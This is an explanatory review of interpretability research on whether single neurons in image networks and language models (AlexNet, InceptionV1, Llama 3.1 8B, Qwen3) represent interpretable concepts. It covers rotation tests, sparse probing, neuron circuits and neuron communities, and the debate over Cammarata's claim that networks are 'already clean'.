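Bau and colleagues tested the claim numerically in Network Dissection. They randomly rotated the activity of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet-type scene network. They then scored the 256 new directions as they had scored the neurons, by how well each one outlined a labelled concept. If most directions were equally meaningful, the rotation would change which concepts appeared but not how many.

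The number of different concepts that the layer matched fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew as the axes moved further. Zhou and colleagues later rotated the axes in two more AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on a larger set of scene categories, and found large drops in both.

The rotation did not remove any information, because a next layer with weights WQᵀ would classify every picture exactly as before. Bau and colleagues concluded that a layer can be just as good for classification without interpretable neurons. Their result also became part of the case for studying single neurons, and *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* cites it before examining what those neurons contribute to accuracy.

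### How both results can hold

In Szegedy and colleagues' test, viewers could notice any resemblance among the pictures, including "a loop at the lower left". Network Dissection counted only concepts on a fixed list, and only if a direction's activations outlined them in the picture. A random direction whose most activating pictures all had a similar curve would therefore look meaningful to the viewers but would not count in Network Dissection.

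The top pictures for a random direction may also look alike simply because the layer puts similar pictures close together. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations are about (3, 1) for handwritten 2s and (1, 3) for 5s. The direction (0.8, 0.6) gives the 2s a score of 3.0 and the 5s a score of 2.6. If activations vary little within each group, the top pictures will all be 2s, even though nobody chose the direction to detect them. In a layer that separates ten digits well, most directions will have one digit that scores highest. The rows of pictures therefore show that the layer groups similar images, but they are little evidence about whether any direction is a natural unit.

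The 80% fall still left a fifth of the concepts, so some random directions did match a concept. The count also includes each concept only once, so the number of matching directions could have fallen by less than 80% if many rotated directions matched the same common concept.

On balance, the rotation test is much better evidence, and it shows that neurons in these networks line up with nameable concepts more often than expected by chance. But a random direction is a weak comparison, because someone looking for the cat direction in a layer would not choose one at random.

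### Directions chosen to fit a concept

In 2018, Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi compared the best single filter for each concept with a learned combination of all the filters in a layer. Their method, Net2Vec, learned a weight for each filter so that the weighted sum of the feature maps outlined the concept as well as possible. Most concepts needed several filters, and a filter often helped to represent several concepts. They also argued that earlier work, by concentrating on the strongest responses, had favoured neurons that were easy to interpret.

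A learned combination of filters should do at least as well as the best single neuron on the pictures used for fitting, because that neuron is one of the combinations available. A higher score for the combination therefore proves little by itself. The number of filters it needs is more informative. This was usually more than one, as Agrawal and colleagues had found when they counted the neurons needed to recognise an object class.

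Wes Gurnee and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in 2023 with sparse probing, which trains classifiers that can use only a chosen number of neurons. If a classifier that uses one neuron works nearly as well as one that uses many, a single neuron may represent the feature. They examined more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, many neurons responded to several unrelated word combinations, and identifying one combination required several neurons together. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a broad context, such as French text.

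Neither method tests whether people find the resulting directions easier to understand. Julien Colin and colleagues tested this in 2024, in three experiments with 560 participants. They compared neurons in an image classifier with directions from a method that, like a sparse autoencoder, describes each picture with a few learned features. People found the learned directions easier to interpret, especially in the deepest layers, which the dispute over class-selective neurons is mostly about. The learned directions also contributed more to the classifier's decisions. So although the neurons' axes are special in image networks, they are not the best directions available.

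### A grammar test for neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reopened the comparison for language models. They asked how many neurons a model needs for a task, and whether it needs fewer sparse autoencoder features. A circuit is the set of components that perform a task, together with the connections between them.

The comparison depends partly on where one looks for neurons. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, alternates attention layers with blocks called MLPs. In an MLP, a large set of neurons applies an activation function, and weights then compress the results into a shorter list of numbers. The activation function gives the neurons a privileged basis, but the compressed list comes from weighted sums alone, so its axes have no such advantage. Earlier comparisons with autoencoders had used the compressed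 list. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

The task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Some sentences put a distracting noun in between, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The test went as follows:

1. Take 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.
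2. Estimate how much each neuron contributes to the preference for the correct verb. The estimate multiplies the change in the neuron's activation between the two sentences by the effect of a small change in that activation on the preference.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest estimates as the circuit.
4. On 40 new pairs, fix every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation and measure the preference again.
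5. Do the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving the other neurons free.

If *m* is the preference for the correct verb, step 4 gives a score called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m_full is the preference in the intact model and m_none is the preference with every neuron fixed. If m_full is 4, m_none is 0 and the circuit alone gives 3.6, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. Step 5 applies the same formula to the neurons outside the circuit, which should score near 0 if the circuit is good.

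In Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons, roughly 100 were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller. This result depended on the method for estimating contributions. With an older method, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than feature circuits. A newer method, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as approximately linear when calculating the estimates, removed this difference. Arora and colleagues used the newer method only to choose the neurons, and ran the final tests on the original model.

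The comparison used one existing set of autoencoders, and others might perform better. These autoencoders also rewrote activity at neighbouring points in the network, including the compressed list, rather than the neurons' own activations. But the result removes a common reason for abandoning neurons, which was that any explanation based on them would have to include far too many.

Arora and colleagues also asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large contributions and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which formed six groups. One group concerned Texas, and another promoted the names of capitals. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing a single neuron in the capitals group made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of 50 similar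 questions.

This is causal evidence that a single neuron can have a large and understandable effect. The 23 neurons may not be representative, though, since the researchers chose them partly because their descriptions made sense. Changing the group labelled "state" did not alter the model's top answer. Arora and colleagues also acknowledged that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

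### Groups of neurons that recur

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons without first choosing a task such as subject-verb agreement. They ran 10 million short texts through Llama 3.1 8B and estimated which five neurons in each layer contributed most to the model's prediction of the next token. They then looked for groups of neurons that appeared together unusually often, which they called communities.

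They then tested the communities on new texts by setting neurons to zero and measuring the change in the model's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is 0 if the predictions are unchanged. If the model was certain of a word and the change halves that word's probability, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. A community explained a prediction, within a set of layers, if it met three conditions:

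- Removing the community gave a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Removing nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers also gave at least 0.7, so the layers mattered.
- Keeping the community and removing nearly all the other neurons in those layers gave at most 0.2.

The exceptions were a few "always on" neurons, which contribute to a large share of predictions. The researchers left these in place when they removed the others.

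One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 texts ending in "an", removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six plus four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave 0.053. Conversely, Shilov and colleagues found that 99.7% of the 20,339 texts where the full community passed the tests ended in "an". Unlike AlexNet's butterfly neuron, this community does well on both checks, although "an" is much easier to detect than a butterfly.

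The six neurons are also highly redundant. On 100 texts where the community worked, with nearly all the other neurons in the six layers already off, the researchers tried every possible subset:

| Community neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except the two in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect on its own, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in a text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

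Communities of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of the new texts, and of at least twelve layers for 3.3%. In a smaller comparison, shuffling neurons between communities reduced coverage from 9.9% to 2.9%, so some of the coverage would arise by chance. About nine in ten predictions remain unexplained, but communities could account for more of them than this method shows, because it examines only the last position in a text and assigns each neuron to only one community at each setting, although a neuron may take part in several.

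### Generalisation instead of mixing

These studies don't explain why so many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. Nick Cammarata, who helped discover the car feature among InceptionV1's dog neurons, argued in October 2026 that he and his colleagues had misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, he attributes most such cases to what he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron first responds to one pattern, then also to others, each related to an earlier one. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic.

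On this view, when a network has too few neurons, each one covers a broader concept. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one might have separate neurons for different kinds of car. Under superposition, a neuron in the small network would instead combine unrelated things that seldom appear together. Cammarata also disputes that InceptionV1 stored its car feature among the dog neurons for later layers to recover, because he found that nothing in the network uses that combination. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, he now thinks the neuron for cats and car fronts responds to a V shape found in both.

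Cammarata's most direct evidence comes from a version of InceptionV1 with newer architectural features but the same size and training data. He judged 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easily interpretable, compared with almost none in the original, which suggests that the original architecture was much of the reason its neurons were hard to interpret. In Qwen3-32B, a language model, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with a different function for each sign counts as two clean poles. He calls the figures preliminary and says they depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one function.

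That last choice is a serious difficulty because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things, and someone who knows both ends can usually invent the links between them. Watching a neuron acquire its responses during training, as Cammarata did, is a better test, because the offshoots should appear in a sensible order. His essay is a working hypothesis, and reactions to it have been mixed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put researchers' understanding of top models' inner workings at less than 0.01%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes it, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

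A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether short descriptions of neurons could predict their behaviour in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its groups of neurons. Given a neuron's description, an AI judge could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Using the descriptions, the researchers also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. They found that most neurons had one role or one dominant role, though some were polysemantic.

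As with the butterfly neuron, 95% accuracy can still mean mostly false alarms if the neuron rarely fires. The descriptions may therefore summarize strong responses well but be too imprecise to find them in ordinary text.

Tigges and colleagues also silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert groups at each step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is far more than anyone could read.

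### Useful neurons without one neuron per class

This work revives the case for studying neurons directly. Its evidence is stronger than the pictures of the 2010s because much of it comes from changing neurons and observing the effect. The work does not support the older idea that a network recognises each category with its own neuron, since controlling the choice between "is" and "are" took about 100 neurons, even though the distinction has only two classes.

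Few of the communities resemble category detectors. Shilov and colleagues had a language model sort a large sample of them by function. In that sample, 42% complete common phrases such as "each other" and 20% suppress a particular word. Another 9% are for a topic, such as football or abstract algebra. These are the closest to class-selective neurons, and they accounted for 3% of the explained texts.

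Factual knowledge also seems to be spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. They also found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. The same neuron can still contribute to unrelated facts at different moments. For example, one neuron promotes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper, so its effect on the output is consistent even though it does not represent either John.

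A model also doesn't necessarily use the same neurons each time it does a task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five language models. For each example, they took the 10% of neurons that contributed most as the circuit. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Removing these recurring neurons still reduced performance on the task, and did so far more than removing another task's recurring neurons.

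The low overlap may partly reflect the generous cutoff of ten per cent, which is more than 22,000 neurons in these models. Many of those neurons probably contribute little and vary by chance. The grammar sentences that Arora and colleagues used were also much more alike than a set of science questions. Still, a circuit that explains one example well may not describe how the model does the task in general.

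Single neurons can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen by their descriptions and effects generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.
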